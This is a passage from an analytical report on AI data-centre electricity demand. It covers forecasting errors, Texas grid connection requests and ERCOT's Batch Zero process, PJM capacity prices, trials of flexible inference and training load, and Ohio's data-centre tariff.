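The 2030 figure looks far too high. It exceeds the 226 GW that the IEA expects for all the world's data centres that year, and reaching it from 68 GW would require adding 86 GW a year, about three times what current memory production can support. The same growth rate can therefore give a good forecast for two or three years ahead but a very bad one for five years, which is about how long it takes to get a gas turbine.

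The shipment-based forecasts have only a short record. LBNL's new estimate for 2024 is at the low end of the range in its earlier report, mainly because analysts revised down the number of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported the IEA's first forecast, from April 2025, which projected that consumption would reach about 945 TWh by 2030. If consumption grew to that level at a constant annual rate from 415 TWh in 2024, it would have been 476 TWh in 2025. The IEA now estimates 485 TWh for 2025, which is 17% more than in 2024 and only 2% above the 476 TWh implied by its forecast.

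This test is weaker than it appears, because the IEA calculated the 485 TWh with the same kind of model that produced the forecast. When it published the figure in April 2026, the large technology companies had not yet reported their 2025 consumption. A single year also does little to show which forecast is more accurate, because LBNL and the IEA both project 22% growth in American data centres' electricity use in 2025 and only later diverge, reaching a gap of 223 TWh by 2030.

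## How do grid operators turn connection requests into planned capacity?

By June 2026, data-centre developers and other large customers had asked to draw about 474 GW from the Texas grid, more than five times its record peak. The large sites already running there in April had a combined peak of about 6 GW. Grid operators have to plan for some amount between those two figures. Most discount the requests to allow for projects that fail, start late or use less power than they asked for. For the Texas requests, changing the discount by five percentage points changes the planned capacity by about 24 GW.

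### Why requests overstate demand

A connection request is a developer's application to draw a stated amount of power from the grid at a particular site. The utility and the grid operator study whether the lines and transformers there can carry the load and, if not, what they would have to build. Filing costs little compared with building a data centre, and an early request doesn't oblige the developer to build anything.

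Developers often apply in several places for the same project. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as sensible risk management, since a developer can't know which site will get power and permits soonest. But each utility may add the project to its own forecast. Developers of wind, solar and storage have long done the same, and historically less than a quarter of the projects in those queues have reached commercial operation, though the share for data centres may be higher or lower.

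Some requests are speculative. A developer may apply without a tenant, hoping to sell the site once it has a power allocation. Requests also exceed actual use because some are oversized and buildings fill slowly, which keeps average connection use well below 100%. Because slow filling only delays demand, while duplicate requests never produce any, a planner who discounts both by the same percentage will probably underestimate demand in later years.

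### A discount for each project

For one project in a given year, the usual calculation is

expected peak = requested power × probability of completion × share energised by that year × share of the request actually used.

"Energised" means connected and able to draw power. The third factor accounts for campuses that open in phases, and the last compares the site's actual peak demand with the capacity it has been given.

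Suppose one developer has applied for 400 MW at each of two sites, one in the north and one in the south, and will build at most one of them. There is a 45% chance that it picks the north, a 25% chance that it picks the south and a 30% chance that it gives up. Another developer wants 300 MW. The table uses invented numbers to show the calculation for 2031.

| Project | Requested | Probability of completion | Share energised | Share used | Expected peak |
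|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern site | 400 MW | 45% | 75% | 70% | 94.5 MW |
| Southern site | 400 MW | 25% | 75% | 70% | 52.5 MW |
| Other developer | 300 MW | 60% | 100% | 70% | 126 MW |
| Total | 1,100 MW | | | | 273 MW |

The expected peak is a quarter of the requested power. A planner who didn't know that two of the requests were alternatives might give each a 70% chance, since the developer has a 70% chance of building something. The total would then be 420 MW, 54% too high.

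Each of the two developers' projects would draw 210 MW in 2031 if built. If the developers' decisions are independent, there is a 12% chance of no new load, a 46% chance of 210 MW and a 42% chance of 420 MW. The expected peak of 273 MW is the probability-weighted average of these three outcomes and is not itself a possible outcome.

Such differences partly cancel out across hundreds of projects, unless a fall in AI investment stops many at once, but they don't cancel out at a single substation. The northern site will need either nothing or 210 MW in 2031, rising to 280 MW once fully energised, so equipment sized for 94.5 MW would be wrong in either case. Spare capacity elsewhere may not help. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a region with plenty of energy may still have little firm capacity at the proposed connection point.

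### What Texas has built so far

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid. ERCOT (2026) defines a large user as a single site with peak demand above 75 MW, and reports that demand on the grid peaked at a record 85,508 MW in August 2023. Requests from large users totalled 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Billo (2026) told ERCOT's board in *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* that requests had reached 410 GW by late March 2026.

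The 474 GW figure for June comes from *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to the Texas Senate. Data centres account for about 90% of the 474 GW.

ERCOT designed its old process, which studied projects one by one, for a queue of 40 to 50, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025 and 198 in the first quarter of 2026. Some of the 2026 requests may have come from developers who wanted a place in the queue before the rules changed that summer.

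ERCOT (2026) published a breakdown of the queue for April, when it stood at about 446 GW.

| Status in April 2026 | Power | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to draw power but not operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) explains that the last row adds up each site's highest recorded draw, whenever it occurred. The sites together therefore probably draw less than 5.9 GW at any one moment, but are probably entitled to use more.

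Most of the requests are less than 18 months old and many are for power years from now, so the 1.3% isn't a completion rate. Growth is also speeding up. According to Billo, ERCOT's stability assessment for the last quarter of 2026 covers about 3.9 GW of large loads expected to connect that quarter. Even if all of them connect on schedule, some will take years to reach full demand.

### Completion rates from older projects

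Projects whose planned start dates have passed give better evidence. ERCOT's *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025-2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025) looked at projects due to start between 2022 and 2024. Large loads of all kinds started about 220 days late on average, and data centres drew 49.8% of the power they had requested.

ERCOT combined the 49.8% with a second discount for "officer letter" loads. These have no signed connection contract, but an executive at the local utility has vouched for them in writing. Of the officer-letter load due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025, according to ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025). A 100 MW data centre in this category therefore counted as

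100 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW.

ERCOT counted loads with signed contracts in full.

The 27.6% share is probably too low for a 2031 forecast of the projects it was measured on. Some of the 2024 projects missing in February 2025 were presumably delayed rather than cancelled, given the average delay of 220 days, and recently opened data centres were still filling up. The two factors behind the 27.6% may also overlap, if the 55.4% already reflects sites that were connected but drawing less power than they had requested.

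However, the same share could be too high for today's queue. The record dates from when far fewer developers were applying, and speculative requests are probably more common now.

### From 368 GW to Batch Zero

In April 2026 ERCOT published a forecast with few of these discounts. Based on data that utilities supplied under the planning rules, the forecast peak was 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032 (*Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast*, 2026). ERCOT immediately said that it believed growth would be lower and that the forecast was "not a prediction of what will be built".

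The forecast was already too high for its first year. Its peak for 2026 was about 112 GW, while ERCOT itself expected 90.5 to 98 GW that summer, according to Utility Dive. ERCOT (2026) reported a June peak of 82.8 GW, 5.4 GW more than a year earlier.

ERCOT offered the state's utility commission two ways to correct the forecast. One would apply the completion rate of computing loads that were due to start by March 2026. The other would use the results of Batch Zero, a new process for studying large loads together instead of one by one. In June the commission chose Batch Zero, as ERCOT had recommended.

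In its June newsletter, ERCOT (2026) explained that Batch Zero sorts connection requests by how far they have advanced. "Base load" projects have completed their studies and receive the full power they requested. For "studied load" projects, ERCOT works out how much power the grid can reliably supply in each year from 2028 to 2032. The rest wait for a later batch. Vegas gave preliminary results as of 28 July.

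| Preliminary treatment | Projects | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | 150 | 65 GW |
| Base or studied load, still to be decided | 49 | 25 GW |
| Studied load | 127 | 114 GW |
| Left out: no model of how the site responds to grid disturbances | 47 | 20 GW |
| Left out: no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW |

The sorting removed 59% of the requested power, but about 205 GW was still eligible, twice the "roughly 100+ GW" that ERCOT had expected in June. Developers also have to post financial security and sign statements about their projects. ERCOT planned to check a sample of those statements against evidence such as equipment orders, land agreements and tenant contracts.

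There is a strong case for using the 65 GW base-load figure to plan power lines, because ERCOT has promised these projects their full request and has to be able to deliver it. The commissioners also liked that the figure rests on rules the industry had debated at length. But it is probably too high as an estimate of how much generating capacity Texas needs. If the projects use half of what they requested, as earlier data centres did, they would draw about 32 GW, part of which is already on the system. The commission's choice corrects for immature projects but does little about requests that are larger than the projects need.

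In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre connection request (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Developers who don't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the local community could lose access to the grid. The order interrupted the final Batch Zero classifications, which were due on 7 August. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT aimed to file its audit report on 10 December and didn't yet know how long the study would be delayed.

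Grid operators can't simply set proposed power stations against the requests, because the queue for new generation has the same weakness. By the end of June, developers in Texas had applied to connect 463 GW of generation and storage, close to the 474 GW of demand. According to Latitude Media, only about 23 GW of new generating capacity joined the grid between 2024 and 2025.

Alberta's grid operator instead limited new large loads to 1.2 GW in total until 2028, the amount it judged the system could carry. It had received more than 16 GW of requests by mid-2025, in a province whose record peak demand is about 12 GW. A cap protects the grid without requiring anyone to estimate how many projects are real. But it doesn't show how much demand there will be after 2028, and a speculative project that gets a share of the cap may keep out a real one.

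### Methods elsewhere

The California Energy Commission, which prepares the state's official demand forecast, uses a method close to the formula above. It multiplies requested capacity by a utilisation factor, to allow for sites that draw less than their requested capacity, and by a confidence factor that is higher for projects further along. Because the factors are separate, the commission can raise utilisation if new buildings draw more power than older ones, without changing its estimate of how many projects will be completed.

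Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, a utility in the world's largest cluster of data centres, forecasts demand building by building. A utility with many finished data centres on its network can compare each new one with similar buildings it already meters, and can see whether construction has started. This method works well for the next few years but is little help in forecasting demand from buildings that nobody has proposed yet. A utility with its first data-centre customer also has no meter readings from similar buildings to use for comparison.

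Georgia Power uses a Monte Carlo model, which simulates the future many times. Each run randomly selects whether each project goes ahead, when it starts and how much power it takes, using probabilities that the company sets. The result is a range of totals with a likelihood for each. Simulating the three projects in the earlier example would give 0, 210 and 420 MW in about the same proportions as the hand calculation. Simulation is useful when there are too many projects to list every combination.

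Critics of the Georgia model, including staff of the state's utility regulator, objected mainly to its inputs. Georgia Power had little experience of projects this large, so the probabilities depended heavily on its own judgement, and many of the projects had no signed contract. The company also earns a return on the power stations it builds, which gives it a reason to prefer a high forecast. If the assumed completion rate is too high, the forecast will be too high even after ten thousand simulation runs. The regulator still approved about 10 GW of new supply in December 2025.

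A published record of what happened to old requests would improve all of these methods. ERCOT, with its figures of 49.8% and 55.4%, is a rare example of a grid operator that has measured its discounts against completed projects.

### How the forecast sets prices in PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the largest grid in the United States, which serves Washington DC and all or part of 13 states, including Virginia. In Texas, an inflated forecast mostly affects plans, but in PJM's region it also affects electricity bills, because the forecast helps set the price in a capacity auction. The auction pays power stations and other suppliers to be available in a future year, whether or not anyone needs their electricity.

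PJM publishes a new load forecast each January. Utilities submit the large loads they expect, and PJM reviews them and adds those it accepts. It then calculates

reliability requirement = forecast peak × a factor that allows for reserves and plant failures.

Suppliers offer "accredited" megawatts, meaning the part of a plant's capacity that PJM can count on when supplies are short. Xie, Kim and colleagues describe the usual target as shortages on no more than one day in ten years. PJM draws a demand curve around the capacity requirement, with a higher price when suppliers offer less. A higher demand forecast moves the whole curve, so the price rises even if no supplier has changed its offer.

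The price for 2024/2025 was $28.92 per megawatt-day. The table shows the next three auctions, with the extra cost that Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes to data centres.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Attributed to data centres | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | $8.8 billion |
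| 2027/2028 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | $9.9 billion |

The market monitor got these figures by rerunning each auction without data-centre load. They add up to $23.1 billion, or 49% of the total cost. The rest, which customers would have paid even without data centres, nearly doubled over the three years, so other causes were also raising costs. PJM and others have pointed to the closure of old power stations, slow construction of new ones and stricter accreditation rules.

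The monitor's calculation removes both data centres that are already running and those that exist only in the forecast. It is therefore a reasonable estimate of what data centres cost other customers, but it doesn't show how much of that cost comes from forecasting error. Unlike a running data centre, which already needs power, an unbuilt one raises the price only because PJM expects it to open. If it never does, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

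PJM's auction for 2027/2028 bought 6,623 MW less than the reliability requirement. The forecast peak had risen by about 5,250 MW since the previous auction, and nearly 5,100 MW of that came from data centres. Without that data-centre growth, the auction would still have been at least 1,500 MW short, and the price would probably have stayed at the cap. A moderate error in one year's forecast may therefore have no effect on the price when supply is this tight. The same error would have mattered more in 2025/2026, when the price was below the cap.

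In PJM's auction for 2028/2029, the shortfall was 6,831 MW. A shortfall means that PJM has less reserve than it wants for a very hot day or a run of plant failures, not that there will be blackouts. For 2027/2028, the reserve was 14.8% of peak demand, against a target of 20%. If some of the forecast data centres open late, the gap will shrink even without new power stations.

### Checking the queue against chip supply

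A developer may apply in Texas, Ohio and Georgia for one project, so no grid operator can see all the duplicate requests. Chip supply could expose some of them, because a data centre can't draw much power without servers, and the regional forecasts together shouldn't require more AI chips than manufacturers can make.

Even a rough check would have raised doubts about ERCOT's April forecast, which showed peak demand in Texas growing by 90 GW between 2029 and 2032, or 30 GW a year. The memory shortage limits the whole world to about 25 GW of new AI servers a year, or 30 GW with a PUE of 1.2. Texas would have needed the equivalent of the world's entire present supply each year. Production may well grow by then, and some of the forecast load isn't AI, but few people would expect one state to get close to that share.

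The queue as a whole is also too large to be a plausible forecast. Data centres account for roughly 430 GW of the Texas requests, nearly twice the 226 GW of capacity that the IEA expects all the world's data centres to have in 2030.

The smaller Batch Zero figure, 65 GW of base load, is harder to rule out. It would be 44% of the 148 GW of grid connections that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects American data centres to need in 2030. That is a high share for one state, but the base load also includes other industries, and some of it won't connect until after 2030.

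Chip supply limits total data-centre demand nationally, but it can't show which projects will fail. If the regional forecasts added up to twice what chip supply allows, a planner in Texas still wouldn't know whether to cut the local forecast by half, by more or not at all.

There is little sign that grid operators routinely check their forecasts against chip supply. ERCOT's two options for correcting its forecast both relied on the record or status of Texas projects. In 2025, London Economics International, a consultancy, compared American demand forecasts with global chip production. It found that the forecast growth to 2030 would take more than 90% of the world's new chips, although the United States accounts for less than half of chip demand. An environmental group that opposes new gas plants paid for the work. A grid operator could easily repeat the comparison with its own numbers. It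 would be most useful if several did so together, since each would have to say how much of the national chip supply it was counting on.

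## Can inference use less power when the grid is short?

AI data centres can cut their power use for a few hours, mainly by slowing or postponing work that nobody is waiting for. In field trials, small clusters running training and batch jobs cut their power use by a quarter or more. Live chat allows smaller cuts. A simulated site that sent half its queries to whichever model used less power saved 8% on average, and less during busy evenings.

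### Daily cycles and fast swings

Inference load rises and falls with user activity. Mughees and colleagues describe strong daily and weekly patterns, with surges around events. Patel, Chen and colleagues simulated a site using a week of chat requests to Microsoft's Azure service. The site drew between 6 and 9.1 MW, with an average of 7.3 MW, and was busy in the evenings. Household demand is also high in the early evening on many grids, so it can coincide with high inference load. Agents probably flatten the daily cycle because they can work through the night, but a company that runs them only in office hours adds to the afternoon load.

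A data centre's power draw also changes within seconds. In a training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, and the site's draw can fall from nearly full to an idle level of 20–25%. The IEA reports swings at AI data centres of tens of megawatts, around half of rated capacity, in less than a second. Live inference tends to be smoother because requests arrive at different times. In five recordings from single servers, Xie, Kim and colleagues found that training power varied mostly over 1 to 10 seconds and live inference power mostly over tens of seconds or longer.

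Operators handle fast swings in power demand with on-site equipment. Capacitors absorb changes that last milliseconds, and lithium-ion batteries absorb longer ones. Software can also smooth the load, though it often wastes electricity to do so. These measures do little to reduce demand at peak hours. If a site's load swings between 50 and 100 MW, the grid must still supply a steady 75 MW after smoothing for as long as the job runs.

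A reduction in data-centre load is useful to the grid only if it comes on request and at a controlled rate, because a sudden drop in load can be as harmful as a sudden rise. When a fault on a power line disturbs the voltage, data centres may switch to backup power all at once. In July 2026 a fault in northern Virginia disconnected more than 3 GW of data-centre load in this way, and the regional voltage rose until operators restored normal conditions.

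### Ways to cut power for a few hours

A site can draw less power from the grid by using its own batteries or generators, running its cooling less, or changing its computing. Reducing cooling saves little at an efficient AI site, where all overhead, including cooling, takes only about 13% of the power, and cooling is hardest to reduce on hot afternoons. The table compares the other main methods.

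| Method | Cost in response time or output | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone batch work | Results arrive hours later | The site needs spare capacity later |
| Pause training | The run finishes later | The job must save its state first |
| Cap chip power | Little speed lost under a mild cap, much more under a deep one | No saving if the chip already draws less than the cap |
| Send queries to another region | About 30 milliseconds in one test | The other region needs spare chips and power |
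| Use a smaller model | None for easy queries, worse answers for hard ones | The smaller model needs spare capacity |
| Run on batteries | None while the charge lasts | Stored energy, and the need to recharge |

Power caps suit training better than live replies. An H100 generating text often draws only 34–60% of its rated power, so a cap must be below that level to reduce the draw. A cap that low may slow prefill, the stage that processes the prompt, because prefill draws much more power. Users would then wait longer for the first word.

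Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, tested moving inference traffic between two clusters of 80 H100s in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago. For three hours they capped the Ashburn chips at 375 W, 54% of their rating, and took some out of service. About 10% of the traffic moved to Chicago, where power rose by 3.1 kW. The average wait for the first token in Ashburn grew by about 30 milliseconds, which few people would notice. The requests came from a benchmarking tool, not customers. Both cities are on PJM's grid, so a move like this could relieve overloaded lines in Virginia but would help much less with a shortage across all of PJM.

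Batteries can reduce a data centre's demand on the grid without slowing its computing. The IEA estimates that data centres could have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, but that figure measures how much power they could deliver at once, not how long they would last. Cutting grid demand by 25 MW for three hours takes 75 MWh, while a battery that only has to run a 100 MW site for five minutes, until its generators start, needs about 8 MWh. Operators may also hesitate to drain their backup supply on the days when the grid is most likely to fail.

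### Sending queries to a smaller model

Patel and colleagues studied whether a site could save power without delaying any queries. In their method, the site runs a large and a small model side by side. Some queries need the large model, some go only to the small one, and "flexible" queries can go to either. When the grid is short of power, the site sends more of the flexible queries to the small model.

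To predict the saving, they first work out how many requests each server has in progress. A request needs s passes through the model, one for each output token plus a few for the prompt, and with b requests in progress each pass takes t₀ + t₁ × b, as before. By a rule known as Little's law, b also equals the arrival rate λ multiplied by the time each request stays. Combining the two gives

b = λ × s × t₀ ÷ (1 − λ × s × t₁).

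With the earlier round numbers of 10 milliseconds for t₀ and 0.05 milliseconds for t₁, and 300 passes per request, a server receiving 20 requests a second has 86 in progress. At 40 a second, it has 300. A measured power curve for each model then converts b into watts, and adding up the servers' power gives the site's total.

A site has less choice over which model handles requests as it gets busier. In one test, three servers running the larger model could together handle about 65 requests a second, and one server running the smaller model could handle 69. When 66 requests arrived each second, all of them flexible, the small model could take anywhere from 1% to 100% of them. When 119 arrived, it had to take at least 45% to avoid overloading the large model and could take no more than 58%. A site can also save little power when very few requests arrive, so flexibility is greatest at moderate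 load.

Patel and colleagues checked the method on four types of GPU, with models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The predicted range of power was within about 2.8% of the measured range on average. They then simulated a site with 10,000 H100s. Three-quarters of the chips ran Llama 3.1 70B, and the rest ran a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, which handled 3.6 times as many requests per chip.

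| | Half of queries flexible | All queries flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Average possible reduction | 0.6 MW (8%) | 1.19 MW (16%) |
| Average power in a four-hour event, normally 7.28 MW | 6.7 MW | 6.1 MW |
| Energy saved in the event | 2.4 MWh | 4.8 MWh |

The site achieved 90% of the reduction in about ten seconds, roughly the time replies already in progress take to finish. The savings are small partly because the simulation holds the power of host machines, networking and similar equipment constant. With its share of cooling, that equipment uses 3.6 MW, about half of the site's average power.

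In the evening, with half of the queries flexible, the possible reduction fell to 0.49 MW, about 5% of the site's weekly peak. A busier site could probably cut less, since this one never used more than about 60% of its capacity. The simulation's normal routing also favours the method, because it sends many flexible queries to the large model even though the small one would do. A cost-conscious operator might already use the small model for those queries all year, which would lower its bills but leave less power to cut in an emergency.

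### Field trials

The best-known trial took place at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix in May 2025. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes how software from the start-up Emerald AI controlled 256 Nvidia A100s. Nvidia, EPRI and the local utility Salt River Project took part. On two days of the trial, the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours while local demand peaked. It ramped down and back up over 15 minutes, and its power didn't rise above the earlier level afterwards, as it might have if all the delayed work had restarted at once.

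The team sorted jobs into four tiers according to how much average speed they could lose over three to six hours: 0%, 10%, 25% or 50%. The software paused jobs, gave them fewer chips or capped the chips' power. Across 33 experiments and 212 jobs, every job stayed within its limit. Real-time inference was in the strictest tier, so the software applied none of these controls to it.

How hard it is to cut power depends on the mix of work. In one of the four mixes, 14 of the 32 servers ran inference that the software couldn't slow down. If all the servers drew equal power, the other 18 had to cut theirs by 44% to reduce the total by 25%. A site running only live chat would have had no servers to slow down.

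Williams and colleagues report a more demanding later trial in London. Over five days, EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent 22 requests, some without warning, to a 130 kW cluster with 96 Blackwell Ultra chips running training, fine-tuning and batch inference. The software had no advance information about which jobs would start or finish next. In a replay of a 2019 emergency, the cluster shed about 30% of its load within 40 seconds. In other tests it held cuts of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours, while the highest-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed.

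Emerald AI sells the software, and its staff led both studies, but the utilities and EPRI set the targets, which makes the results more credible than if the company had designed the tests alone. The larger doubt is whether the results would hold at scale, since the London cluster drew only about as much power as one Blackwell rack, and a 100 MW site would draw nearly 800 times as much. In Phoenix the researchers measured the GPUs' power, not the building's. If GPUs draw 57% of IT power, as in Epoch AI's figures for a Blackwell rack and its network, a 25% cut in GPU power lowers total IT power by only about 14% unless other equipment slows down too.

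### What a 25% cut does to the peak

Suppose a grid's demand reaches 10,000 MW in its highest hour of the year and 9,800 MW in its 51st highest. New data centres draw a constant 100 MW each, but can cut their draw by 25% for 50 hours a year. Suppose also that, as in the table, they all make this cut in the 50 hours of highest demand.

| New load | Highest hour | 51st hour | Increase in annual peak |
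|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 MW | 9,800 MW | – |
| One site, no cuts | 10,100 MW | 9,900 MW | 100 MW |
| One site, with cuts | 10,075 MW | 9,900 MW | 75 MW |
| Twenty sites, no cuts | 12,000 MW | 11,800 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Twenty sites, with cuts | 11,500 MW | 11,800 MW | 1,800 MW |

One flexible site adds 75 MW to the peak instead of 100 MW and gives up 1,250 MWh, or 0.14% of its annual energy. With twenty sites, the 51st hour becomes the new peak, and each site adds 90 MW. The grid operator could do better by staggering the cuts, but each site would still have to be available for more hours as more load takes part.

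The cuts also have to come at the right time. If the grid operator uses up the 50 hours in July and record demand comes in September, the site adds its full 100 MW to that peak. Xie, Kim and colleagues make the same point about reliability studies, where the value of flexible load depends mainly on whether it is available when power is scarce.

### The 76 GW estimate

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), applies this reasoning to most of the United States. It estimates that American grids could serve 76 GW of new load if that load gave up 0.25% of its potential annual energy. A constant 76 GW load would use 666 TWh a year, well above the 457 TWh of growth that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecasts for American data centres between 2024 and 2030.

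They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover about 95% of the country's peak load. For each area they took the highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most the system could serve. They then added a constant new load, L, to every hour and cut it whenever the total exceeded the seasonal limit. The answer is the value of L at which, averaged over the nine years,

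sum of hourly cuts = 0.0025 × L × 8,760 hours.

| Energy given up | New load | Hours with cuts per year | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Giving up 0.25% of annual energy equals a complete shutdown for 22 hours. Spread over 85 hours, that is an average cut of about 26%, close to what the Phoenix cluster managed. But in about 12 of those hours the new load has to drop by more than half, and in an hour when demand from other users matches the historical record, it has to stop altogether. Colangelo and colleagues write that cuts of roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW. This seems to summarise the 0.5% case, in which 25% is the average cut, not the deepest one. A site that can never drop more than 25% would need batteries or generators for the worst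 hours.

The largest omission in Norris and colleagues' method is transmission. It assumes power can flow freely within each area, but in practice a new site could overload a local line even when total demand is below the limit. They say their results can't be taken as an accurate estimate of how much load the system could add. They also leave out response times and the limits on how fast power stations can change their output. In effect, the method assumes that every site gets enough notice and cuts its demand by exactly the right amount in the right hour.

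Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The method doesn't count the reserves that grids keep above their record demand, and a data centre draws less than its maximum much of the time. The IEA also found that current power systems have room for all the data-centre capacity it expects to be added by 2035, if that load is flexible for 0.1% to 1% of hours.

The national total is a poor guide to any one region. Texas's share of the 76 GW is only 6.5 GW, a tenth of the 65 GW its grid operator has provisionally classed as base load. Demand has also grown since 2024 and has probably used up some of the room.

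### Would operators agree to it?

A B300 that costs $43,000 and lasts five years costs about $1 an hour, even when idle. With its share of the server, network and cooling, it accounts for about 3.4 kW of the site's peak demand. A payment for shutting it down would have to reach roughly $290 per MWh to cover the cost of the chip alone, several times what large American customers usually pay for electricity.

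Earlier access to the grid is a much stronger incentive than a payment. A site that cuts its power use by 25% for 50 hours a year loses at most the equivalent of 12.5 hours of full operation. Connecting one month earlier gains 730 hours, enough to make up for 58 years of such cuts. The IEA also expects faster connections to attract operators more than payments would. This incentive works only for new sites waiting for the grid, since data centres with a full connection already have what it offers. It also requires rules that let sites connect sooner if they accept cuts.

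Customers expect service at all hours, and their contracts may include heavy penalties for interruptions. Tiers like those in Phoenix would let customers choose slower service for some jobs, perhaps at a lower price. For live chat, where few users would accept a delay, the operator can rely on batteries or send queries to data centres elsewhere.

Colocation companies may not know which jobs could wait, because their tenants decide what runs on the servers. The IEA suggests that tenants label their work by urgency and agree in advance how long each kind can wait. Colocation companies can also use batteries and generators without knowing anything about the computing, which may be simpler for buildings with many tenants.

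Some companies have moved beyond trials. Google reported in March 2026 that it had contracts with American utilities to cut demand at its data centres by 1 GW, according to Patel and colleagues. In September, Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI founded an alliance to promote flexible sites (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance to Advance Flexible AI Data Centers*). But in June, operators and utilities were still looking for common operating guidelines (Trabish, 2026, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*). Until they agree on how large a cut will be, how long it will last and how much notice it requires, planners can't safely subtract it from peak demand.

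## How do energy policies deal with uncertain demand?

Regulators can decide who pays when a demand forecast is wrong. Large new data centres in central Ohio now have to pay for up to 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Other rules require deposits, offer faster connections to sites that accept power cuts, or make operators report their energy use. Most of these rules are less than two years old, and there is more evidence about their effect on connection requests than on bills.

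### The cost of building too much or too little

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a utility builds lines and substations for a 1 GW data centre and has to recover $200 million a year for them. It charges the customer $200 a year for each kilowatt of peak demand. The table shows who covers the cost, in millions of dollars a year, with and without a contract that makes the customer pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserved.

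| Peak demand | No minimum: data centre pays | No minimum: others pay | 85% minimum: data centre pays | 85% minimum: others pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 500 MW | 100 | 100 | 170 | 30 |
| Site never opens | 0 | 200 | 170 | 30 |

The contract moves most of the loss to the customer whose request caused it, if that customer can still pay. It doesn't improve the forecast, and half of the equipment in the second row still stands idle.

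The loss hurts other customers more when there are fewer of them to share it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, cites a forecast by the utility AES Ohio in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). AES Ohio forecasts 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak demand. If it built for all of that load and only half arrived, the idle capacity would be about as large as its present customers' peak demand.

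Building too little can cost more than building too much, though different people pay. At the earlier estimate of $290 in chip costs per MWh, a company with 500 MW of finished servers and no power would lose about $1.3 billion a year. The idle half of the network in the example costs $100 million a year. This difference helps explain why AI companies will sign contracts that commit them to pay for power they may never use. The gap is smaller when a utility also has to build power stations, because they cost more than wires to leave idle.

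PJM, whose grid also covers Ohio, came close to a large overcommitment in 2026. It initially planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW of new generating capacity for data centres. Utilities then lowered their large-load forecasts, and analysts quoted in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) say the purchase may now be as small as 630 MW. At the capped price in PJM's 2027/2028 capacity auction, the difference of 6,170 MW would cost about $750 million a year. The lower forecasts could also be wrong, but contracts for the original amount would have been hard to undo.

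### Minimum payments in Ohio

AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP), delivers electricity in and around Columbus, where it stopped accepting new data centres in 2023 because its transmission system couldn't carry all the power they had requested. Ohio's utility commission adopted a special tariff in July 2025. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* gives the terms for new sites of 25 MW or more:

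- The contract runs for a build-up period of up to four years, plus eight years.
- During the build-up, the reserved capacity is at least 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of the full amount in successive years.
- A customer without a strong credit rating and large cash reserves has to provide a guarantee or collateral worth half of all the minimum charges.
- A developer that cancels before the connection is ready, or delays by more than a year, repays the full cost of the work.

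For a contract of C megawatts, where C is above 75, the customer pays each month for at least

the smaller of C − 17.5 MW and 0.85 × C.

A 100 MW site therefore pays for at least 82.5 MW and a 1 GW site for at least 850 MW. The minimum was 65% under the previous tariff, according to the law firm Vorys. In the 500 MW case above, other customers would pay $70 million a year with a 65% minimum, compared with $30 million under the new tariff.

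The tariff also gives developers a reason to request less power. A site that expects to peak at 850 MW can reserve 1 GW, a margin of 18%, at no extra cost, but it pays more if it reserves more than that. Recent Texas data centres drew about half of the power they had requested. Under the Ohio terms, they would pay for 1.7 times as much power as they used.

A customer can end the contract once five years have passed since the build-up by paying 36 months of minimum charges. With a four-year build-up, the earliest exit is at the end of year nine of a twelve-year contract, so the fee equals the minimum charges the customer would have owed for the remaining three years.

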